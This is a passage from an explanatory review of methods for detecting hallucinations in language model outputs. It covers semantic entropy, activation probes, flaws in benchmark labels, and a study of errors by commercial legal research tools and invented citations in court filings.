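Semantic entropy ranked third on Llama and second on Mistral with the ROUGE-L labels, but first on both with the judge's labels. The judge's labels were also closer to human ones. In a sample of 200 answers, chosen to include many that the judge and ROUGE-L labelled differently, people confirmed 74% of the errors that the judge marked and 40% of those that ROUGE-L marked.

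Length explains much of the change. A long answer shares a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE-L tends to mark it as wrong even when it is right. EigenScore rises with answer length (the correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it tends to be high for the same correct answers that ROUGE-L marks as wrong.

Answer length also helps detect errors, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In a version of the test with worked examples in the prompt, the average length of the repeated answers had AUROCs of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, using the judge's labels. Semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning, had AUROCs of 0.773 and 0.732, only about 0.05 and 0.02 higher.

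*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), published two months later, still uses the old ROUGE-L rule to decide which answers are wrong when it compares its detector with semantic entropy.

An LLM judge can mislabel answers too, by treating true extra details as errors. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers by three small models, counting an answer as wrong only if it contained something false. By this rule, "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is correct for a question about the color of a clear sky, even if the reference answer is just "Blue". A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

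The researchers then compared automatic labels with human ones. They gave each judge two prompts, one to count anything unsupported by the reference as an error and one to assess factual correctness. The table shows the total results across the three models' answers.

| Source of the labels | Correct answers labelled wrong (of 499) | Wrong answers labelled correct (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the reference | 468 | 6 |
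| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factuality prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factuality prompt | 54 | 58 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 76% of the correct answers as wrong. Most of these labels may have been right by the prompt's standard, since a full-sentence answer nearly always goes beyond a reference of a few words. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer, although the prompt ruled out outside knowledge. It seems to have judged whether the answers were true instead of whether they were faithful to the reference, as other judges did with true additions to summaries. In this case, that brought its labels closer to the human ones.

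Valjakka and colleagues compared labels rather than detectors, but their results suggest how detector rankings could shift. Adding true information makes answers longer, so labels that penalise it should again favour detectors that respond to length. In a separate check, removing the added information from a set of answers cut the share of correct answers labelled wrong from 52.9% to 23.2%.

The problem may also affect the 2024 results for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues told GPT-4 to decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference, a task that Valjakka and colleagues class as a faithfulness test. However, Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones and found it the best of the automatic graders they tried.

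Researchers also disagree about whether refusals are errors. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors, while Valjakka and colleagues do not, because "I am not sure" states nothing false. A detector that flags every refusal would therefore score higher under the first rule than under the second.

### Cost and practical use

Semantic entropy multiplies the computation needed to answer a question. It requires ten extra answers, and the grouping step compares between 9 and 45 pairs of them, each in both directions. Generating the answers takes most of the computation. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), producing 100 answers to each question took over a week on one high-end GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor. The paper therefore proposes a Bayesian estimate designed to need fewer answers. It also corrects a fault in the original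 code, which occasionally put identical answers in different groups.

Perplexity needs only one answer, but its accuracy varied widely between models in the comparison above. It was almost as accurate as semantic entropy on Llama but much less accurate on Mistral. Predicting errors from activations also avoids repeated sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Detectors can also combine semantic entropy with other signals, though this takes more computation. *BEACON* (2026) describes one that adds 30 other measurements, including how answers change when the question is rephrased. Its best run had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. These results come from the paper's own benchmark and compare BEACON's best run with simpler baselines, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

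Semantic entropy appeals to people in medicine because it works with different models and requires no retraining. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Such a gate could stop advice that changes when a doctor repeats the question, but it would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time. Answers with a low entropy score therefore still need to be checked against the patient's record and the medical evidence.

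## Probes: reading errors from a model's internal states

A probe uses activations that the model has already computed while writing its first answer, so it doesn't need the roughly ten extra answers per question that semantic entropy requires. It also needs no outside evidence at the time of use. It does need labelled examples beforehand. Labels based on web searches should train it to detect factuality errors, and labels based on a supplied text should train it to detect faithfulness errors. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show that this difference matters, but also that many probes fail on new material even when the kind of error stays the same.

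### From activations to a probability

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers.

A linear probe takes the activation h at a chosen layer and token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

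p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, and b = −1. The total would be 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4, so the probability of an error would be about 0.60. Training adjusts the weights and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

More complicated classifiers may add little. Aiersilan compared linear probes with small neural networks on twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the two methods' AUROCs never differed by more than about 0.01.

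### Flagging invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find factuality errors in long answers. They targeted entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear start and end in the text. The probes can score each token as the model writes it, whereas FActScore and SAFE have to extract complete claims and then search for evidence.

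The researchers made the labels in three steps:

1. Language models wrote long answers to prompts about people, scientific topics, court cases and published references.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".
3. The researchers counted the last two labels as errors and gave each token the label of its entity.

Because "insufficient information" counts as an error, a real but obscure person can be labelled as invented. The labels also contained other mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted known errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

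A label can also cover more text than the mistake. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. Training therefore began by scoring every token and gradually shifted to requiring a high score for at least one token in each false entity. At test time, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows a version that also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

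| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not used in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics, not used in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The same procedure labelled the long answers for training and testing, so a probe could score higher by reproducing Claude's labelling mistakes. The result on MATH, whose problems have known answers, suggests that the probes learned more than how to reproduce these mistakes. LoRA can change what the model writes, but a penalty for such changes kept the outputs of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B almost the same, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89.

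At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the linear probe caught 65% of the false ones and the LoRA version caught 72%. If 5% of the entities in a text were false, only about a quarter of the flags from either probe would be correct.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions without the probe and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping risky answers raised the share of attempted questions it got right, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

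A probe trained on invented names may miss false statements that contain only real entities, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. Obeso and colleagues also did not train the probe to find contradictions with a source. The wrong metformin dose in the patient-note example, 1,000 mg twice daily, is an ordinary dose, so this training does not prepare the probe to flag it.

### ReDeEP: use of the source against use of memory

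ReDeEP, a detector for retrieval-augmented generation, looks for signs that a model relied on its parametric knowledge instead of the source. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, describe its two measurements:

- **Use of the source:** how much attention the model's "copying heads", components that carry over content from earlier text, give to the source.
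- **Use of parametric knowledge:** how much each layer's feed-forward part, which ReDeEP associates with stored knowledge, changes the model's internal representation.

Low use of the source and high use of parametric knowledge both raise the score. The method assumes that attention shows which information the model used and that the source is correct.

ReDeEP had some of the best published results on RAGTruth, but Dubanowska and colleagues found that most of its score came from a difference between RAGTruth's three tasks. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with the linear probe using its best-performing layer.

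| Task | Outputs with errors | ReDeEP's AUROC | Linear probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

ReDeEP did worse on each task separately than on all three combined. Since most business descriptions contain an error, any score that tends to be higher for them will also tend to be higher for errors. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else, without checking any statements. Its AUROC was 0.71.

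### RAGLens and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, so each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used such features to build RAGLens, which detects faithfulness errors.

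RAGLens records each feature's highest value in the answer, keeps the features most informative about the labels, and adds up their separate contributions to produce a score. A user can therefore see which features raised the score and which words activated them, whereas an ordinary probe's weights are hard to interpret.

With Llama 2 7B, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.75 for the better version of ReDeEP. On Dolly, another collection of answers based on a source, the scores were 0.88 and 0.79. With Llama 2 13B, RAGLens had a smaller lead on Dolly, scoring 0.86 to ReDeEP's 0.84.

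The RAGTruth comparison uses ReDeEP's score for all three tasks together, so part of RAGLens's score may also come from recognising the task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a simpler classifier on sparse-autoencoder features and found no consistent benefit. Their classifier scored 0.71 on all of RAGTruth, compared with 0.80 for a linear probe on ordinary activations, but did slightly better than the probe on question answering.

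### A second model as the reader

Probing the model that wrote an answer requires access to its weights. A user without that access can instead run the source and the finished answer through a second model, called an observer, and probe the observer's activations. The user needs the observer's weights, so it is usually an open model. Unlike the probes of Obeso and colleagues, this method gives a result only after the answer is complete.

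*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemma 2 models as observers. Its probe reads the activation at the full stop that ends the answer. The probe's F1 scores were 0.97 and 0.99 on two collections of news summaries, but the errors were deliberate, since a version of GPT-4.1 had written both the faithful and the unfaithful summaries on request.

The researchers also made ContraTales, 2,000 short stories whose last sentence either fits or contradicts the rest. In one contradiction, a bald character goes for a haircut. Such a sentence may contain no words that look wrong on their own, and the probe's F1 fell to 0.75 in the main comparison, though it reached 0.84 with the largest observer. A detector based on word overlap scored 0.66.

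In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested observers on natural errors. They write that they know of no earlier work of this kind, although O'Neill and colleagues had already used observers. The probe averages the observer's activations over all the answer's tokens, at a layer near the middle, and compresses the result to 512 numbers before classifying it. Without some such restriction, the probe nearly memorised its 15,090 RAGTruth training examples and did worse on new ones.

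On RAGTruth's test set, four observers with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Unlike ReDeEP, they kept most of this performance when each task was scored separately. The largest observer averaged 0.86 over the three tasks. Combining its score with that of LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported words, raised the AUROC on the whole test set to 0.92.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the observers directly whether any part of the answer lacked support. The AUROCs were only 0.42 to 0.73, so the activations contained information that was missing from the models' own verdicts. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers tried only one prompt for all the models.

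The same probe worked on answers by six models, including GPT-4, and leaving a model's answers out of the training data made little difference. But its default threshold did not suit every model. About 10% of the answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained errors, and the probe's F1 on those answers was only 0.40. Many errors are unlabeled in the original RAGTruth dataset, and a probe trained on its labels may miss the same errors.

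Observers can also detect factuality errors in other models' answers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes to spot wrong answers to trivia questions. Probes on the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, were usually the most accurate, even for answers by other models. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model worked almost as well on another model's answers, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Such probes therefore do not depend mainly on the writing model's signs of uncertainty, and may instead rely on the observer's knowledge or on features of the text.

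### Does the kind of error explain the gap?

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) compared a probe from Obeso and colleagues with one trained specifically on faithfulness errors. They built their training data from Wikipedia facts whose references were dated after 23 May 2024. The four models that wrote the responses were too old to have learned these facts in training. Half of the prompts left out the passage containing the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported words in each response.

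RAGognizer adds a small neural network to a language model and trains it together with LoRA adapters. The version in the comparison used Qwen3 4B, while the probe from Obeso and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B. That probe was trained on long factual answers, labeled using web search, and on short trivia answers. The table gives AUROCs for single tokens and for whole answers.

| Test set | Entity probe, tokens | RAGognizer, tokens | Entity probe, answers | RAGognizer, answers |
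|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Ridder and colleagues' own test set | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| HDM-Bench | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| HaluEval questions | – | – | 0.95 | 0.90 |

RAGognizer has an advantage in the second row because it was trained on the same kind of data. Neither detector was trained on RAGTruth, yet the entity probe scored 20 points lower than RAGognizer there on the token-level test. The gap halves when whole answers are scored, so part of it probably comes from how the entity probe was trained. Obeso and colleagues trained it to give a high score to at least one token in an error, whereas the token-level test requires every token in the error to score highly.

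These test sets differ from the entity probe's training data in subject, format and labelling, as well as in the kind of error. Another test by Ridder and colleagues comes closer to isolating the kind of error, because it takes its questions from one collection and varies what the model is given to read. The figures are AUROCs for whole answers.

| What the model received | Entity probe | RAGognizer | MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters |
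|---|---|---|---|
| A passage that contradicts its knowledge | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A passage that agrees with its knowledge | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No passage | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The entity probe scored slightly higher than the other probe when there was no passage, and the two scored almost the same when the passage agreed with the model's knowledge. When the passage contradicted that knowledge, so that an answer could not agree with both, the entity probe scored nine points below the other. We would expect this pattern if the kind of error matters, although the probes also differ in their language models and training data.

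The kind of error therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all 20 points on RAGTruth. MiniCheck, which needs only the text, was the best of the three whenever there was a passage.

Rathmayr and colleagues made a similar comparison. They trained some observer probes on whether answers to questions were correct, without showing the observer any source. On RAGTruth, these factuality probes had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on RAGTruth's own labels. The factuality probes had up to 28 times as many training examples, but the layer and the model's numerical precision also differed, so this gap also has several causes.

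### Failure outside the training data

Dubanowska and colleagues trained or adjusted five detectors on RAGTruth, then tested them on SQuAD, a different dataset with a similar task. With Llama 2 7B, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, with ReDeEP at 0.52 and a linear probe at 0.51. Both datasets involve answering from a supplied text, so a switch from faithfulness to factuality is unlikely to explain the failure.

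Even ReDeEP, which has only a few settings, did not transfer reliably between datasets. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues found no clear advantage for the more elaborate detectors over simple probes on familiar or new data.

Probes for factuality can fail in the same way. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three collections (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third, getting AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57. All three collections have labels for correct and incorrect answers, so again the kind of error did not change. The researchers' own method, which also learns a few extra inputs to the model, reached 0.63 on trivia but at most 0.53 on the other two.

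Some probes transfer to new data. The entity probe kept its accuracy on medical answers not seen in training, probably because they were also long, full of names and numbers, and labelled by the same procedure. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, the AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, even though RAGTruth contains summaries. Training a probe on a task therefore does not guarantee that it will work on the same task in another dataset.

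### Leaked answers in the tests

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress comes from faulty tests. They evaluated 22 detectors on six datasets. In four, the model's input already contained both the correct answer and a false one, so a detector could score well by picking up differences in wording, without detecting anything about how the model behaves when it writes its own answer.

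To measure this, the researchers built a control that compares only the words of the two answers, without using the model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Unlike a detector in ordinary use, the control has access to the correct answer. Its high scores show that the wording reveals the labels, but they do not prove that every detector exploited this.

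A second, more direct experiment used the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, which measures how activations change between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote fresh answers to the same questions. The fresh answers also contained natural errors instead of planted ones, so the leak may not explain the whole drop of 0.34.

Aiersilan's probes, which had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, were also tested on supplied answers, including those in HaluEval. Each input contained only one candidate answer, so the probes could not use a correct answer shown beside a wrong one. They could still have learned the style of ChatGPT's deliberate errors, as the model that Chen and colleagues trained on HaluEval apparently did.

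*PARALLAX* is less convincing about RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their own results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. Other researchers report much higher scores for probes on RAGTruth. One likely reason is that *PARALLAX* used too little training data. It used 500 examples from RAGTruth, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT has over 49,000 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues had trouble with memorisation even with 15,090 examples and far fewer inputs.

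### How detector families compare across tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Every detector judged the same answers, which the tested models had written themselves, so the comparison avoids the problem of supplied answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer using the reference answers and any supplied text.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns of figures are averages for detectors that use only text, those that use word probabilities and those that use internal states. The last column shows SAPLMA, an early probe from 2023 that belongs to the third group.

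| Task | Text only | Probabilities | Internal states | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Summarisation | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Writing code | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Using software tools | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Detectors that used internal states were no better on average than those that did not, because some were close to chance, but the best probes were well ahead on most tasks. Semantic entropy, calculated from five answers instead of the usual ten, scored 0.63 on question answering and 0.51 on retrieval-augmented generation, while perplexity scored 0.76 and 0.71.

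No detector from any family reached 0.70 on summarisation with any of the four main models. The task used XSum, where the journalist's summary sentence often contains facts missing from the article. GPT-4o-mini labelled the outputs using both the article and that sentence, so its labels may mix faithfulness to the article with agreement with the journalist, which would make any detector look worse.

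SAPLMA also had an advantage that a user may not have, because Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another 20% of the same dataset. The results are therefore good evidence that SAPLMA would keep its lead if a company trained it on a few hundred labelled examples of its own outputs, but not if the company applied an already trained probe to new material. Perplexity requires no training examples, and on question answering it was only five points behind SAPLMA.

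## Legal research tools: correct answers and supported answers

Researchers have mostly trained and tested these detectors on news articles, trivia and Wikipedia. Law is a harder test because a lawyer needs both a correct statement of the law and an authority (a case, statute or court rule) that supports it, and a later ruling can overturn both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools and graded their answers by hand for correctness and support. The results show which errors an automatic detector would have to catch.

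### The questions and the tools

All three products use retrieval-augmented generation. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, searches that company's cases, statutes and legal commentary. Thomson Reuters sells the other two. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research also searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions, with no documents to search.

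| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Law that differs between courts or has changed | 70 | Whether the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit lets private parties sue under part of the Voting Rights Act |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels is theft |
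| Facts about a case | 30 | What year was *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank* decided? |

The researchers registered the 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong. They ran the questions between March and May 2024.

### Two grades for each answer

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct. A single false statement made it incorrect, even if that statement was irrelevant to the question. If the answer was correct, graders checked whether its citations supported it. The paper illustrates the labels with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

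| Answer | Correctness | Support | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| It does, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| It does, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| It does not | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
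| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

"Hallucinated" therefore covers both false answers and true answers with a bad citation. Because graders skipped the support check for incorrect answers, the results do not show how often the tools misrepresented their sources.

"Grounded" is also stricter than "faithful". An answer that accurately repeats a retrieved ruling is faithful to it, but Magesh and colleagues count the answer as misgrounded if the ruling comes from the wrong state or a higher court has since overturned it.

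One of three graders with legal expertise labelled each answer. A fourth expert, who had only the written instructions, relabelled 48 of the answers. The final labels matched on 85.4% of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

### How often the tools failed

The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
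|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 63 | 17 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 8 | 43 | 47 |

With 202 questions, the margin of error on the main rates is about five to seven percentage points. Lexis+ AI was clearly the best tool. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it didn't give complete answers to most questions. When they did give complete answers, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool were about as unreliable as GPT-4.

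Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, so longer answers had more opportunities for error. They also take longer to check.

The researchers compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to find the causes of errors, and an error could have more than one cause. 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers contained a reasoning error, often a misreading of a relevant document. Comparing the answer with that document could expose such a mistake. With Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a failure to find the right documents (47%), followed by reliance on an authority that did not apply (38%). A detector that treats the retrieved text as correct would miss many of these errors, because the fault lies in the choice of text.

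### A real case with the opposite ruling

*Robers v. United States* is a Supreme Court case about how much a borrower who obtained a loan by fraud must repay. The law subtracts "any part" of the property that the lender has got back. The Court had to decide whether this includes collateral, such as a house, that the lender takes when the borrower stops paying. Westlaw's tool said that it does and cited *Robers*, but the Court had ruled that it does not, because "the property" meant what the lender had lost.

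The citation looks sound because the case exists, comes from the highest court and concerns exactly this question. A lawyer would have to read the ruling to discover that the answer states the opposite of what the court held. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

A cited opinion sometimes contains the words of a claim that the court did not endorse. Lexis+ AI stated that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion describes that law, but the court struck it down in the same case. A detector like MiniCheck or SummaC, which scores a claim against each passage and keeps the highest score, could easily match the claim to the description and mark it as supported.

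### Three checks on a citation

A citation needs three separate checks, each with its own evidence.

| Check | Evidence needed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A complete database of cases | An invented case |
| Does it support the claim? | The text of the ruling | *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its ruling |
| Is it still good law? | Later rulings and statutes | A rule that a higher court has since overturned |

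A database lookup can settle whether a cited case exists, although a misspelt name or an unpublished decision may produce a false alarm. A language model without access to a database is a poor substitute, as Kim and colleagues found with scientific references.

Other methods look only at the reference itself. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references written by ten models and trained a classifier on features of their text, such as the number of authors. The classifier's AUROC was 0.876, or 0.834 on references from models left out of its training. This is high enough to help decide which references to look up first, but too low to replace looking them up. The classifier was tested on academic references and relied mainly on the list of authors, which legal citations don't have.

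Checking whether a ruling supports an answer is a faithfulness check with the ruling as the source. Magesh and colleagues did not automate this check, so they give no accuracy figure for an automated version. They argued that language models could not reliably tell a court's holding (its decision on the legal question) from its other remarks. The results for LettuceDetect and HHEM on a legal chatbot come from comparisons with the chatbot's reference text, so they do not show how well either detector would identify a holding.

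A ruling's text cannot show whether it is still good law, because it was written before any decision that overturned it. To check, lawyers use citators, services that record how later decisions treated a case, such as Westlaw's KeyCite and LexisNexis's Shepard's. The study did not measure the accuracy of either citator, but two groups of its questions tested whether the AI tools could do similar work. One group asked how a Supreme Court case had treated an earlier one, for example by following or overruling it. The other asked about law that a recent ruling had changed. The table gives the number of accurate answers.

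| Tool | Treatment of an earlier case (20 questions) | Recent changes in law (11 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 8 | 8 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 2 | 4 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 2 |

The samples are small, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. Still, no tool accurately answered even half of the questions about earlier cases.

A citator can also miss an error when it is used to check the wrong case. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive Shepard's symbol. But *Reynolds* took the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer was faithful to its source but false. To catch the error, a checker would have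 to trace the standard back to *Casey* and look up that case in the citator.

In a related fault, Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case with a KeyCite warning. A program that checks only cited claims would then skip the claims most likely to be wrong.

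### The companies' objections and newer products

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a second version of its tool later in 2024, it explained that it was promising reliable links, not perfect answers. Magesh and colleagues reply that the claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also meet that standard. They also cite a report that in early 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025.

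Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" less consistently. One executive seemed to apply it only to invented authorities, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false response. The company refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, then granted it after they published their first results. When they tested the tool, they found the 33% rate, the highest of the three products.

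The paper also answers the objection that its questions are harder than those lawyers usually ask. The researchers agree that their rates are not estimates for everyday use, since only the companies know what customers ask. They wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and difficult questions are enough for that. The failures were also not limited to unusual questions. On 20 questions adapted from bar exam practice papers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on six and Westlaw's tool on seven.

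The rates are now more than two years old. LLRX (2026), a site on legal research and technology, advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. Magesh and colleagues state that their results do not cover LexisNexis's second version. The rates therefore can't be assumed to describe the tools on sale in late 2026.

Court rulings offer some evidence about newer versions, though no error rates. In April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. Other rulings that month named CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé in connection with invented cases. Such attributions often depend on the lawyer's account, and a lawyer facing a penalty has a reason to blame the software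 or, in one case, computer viruses.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. In late December 2025 it had listed about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A separate British list, described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

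Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many others recorded a warning or an order to explain the error. People representing themselves accounted for 885 entries.

Each invented case is evidence that nobody did the easiest check before filing, which is to look the case up. In one New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In a Delaware case, the court found the false citations itself (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Judges sometimes miss them too. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case in which the state's highest court threw out a trial court's order that contained invented citations.

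The database cannot show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many errors went unnoticed. It also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a cited case is missing from every legal database, but showing that a lawyer has misread a real case requires reading it and arguing over its interpretation. An invented case also suggests that AI was used, whereas lawyers often misread cases or cite outdated ones without using AI. A court that finds one of these other mistakes may therefore have no reason to mention AI, and the case would then be left out of the database.

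The entries fit this explanation. Of the 50 newest in early May 2026, 42 recorded invented material. Fifteen recorded a misrepresented authority, but 14 of those also recorded invented material or a false quotation. Courts apparently rarely notice a misrepresentation unless an error that is easier to prove has already made them suspicious. By contrast, Magesh and colleagues published 20 examples of errors by the three legal tools, and none involved an invented case. Part of that difference may come from the tools, since general chatbots without a legal database are more likely to invent cases.

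Some lawyers have corrected only the errors in their filings that were easy to prove. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing attributed false quotations to real cases. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Penalties and costs in that case reached $110,204, the largest sum Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer.

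A citation checker cannot detect invented facts about a case. ChatGPT made up police testimony that a lawyer then used in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Catching that error requires comparing the claimed testimony with the trial record.

### Invented references in research and consultancy

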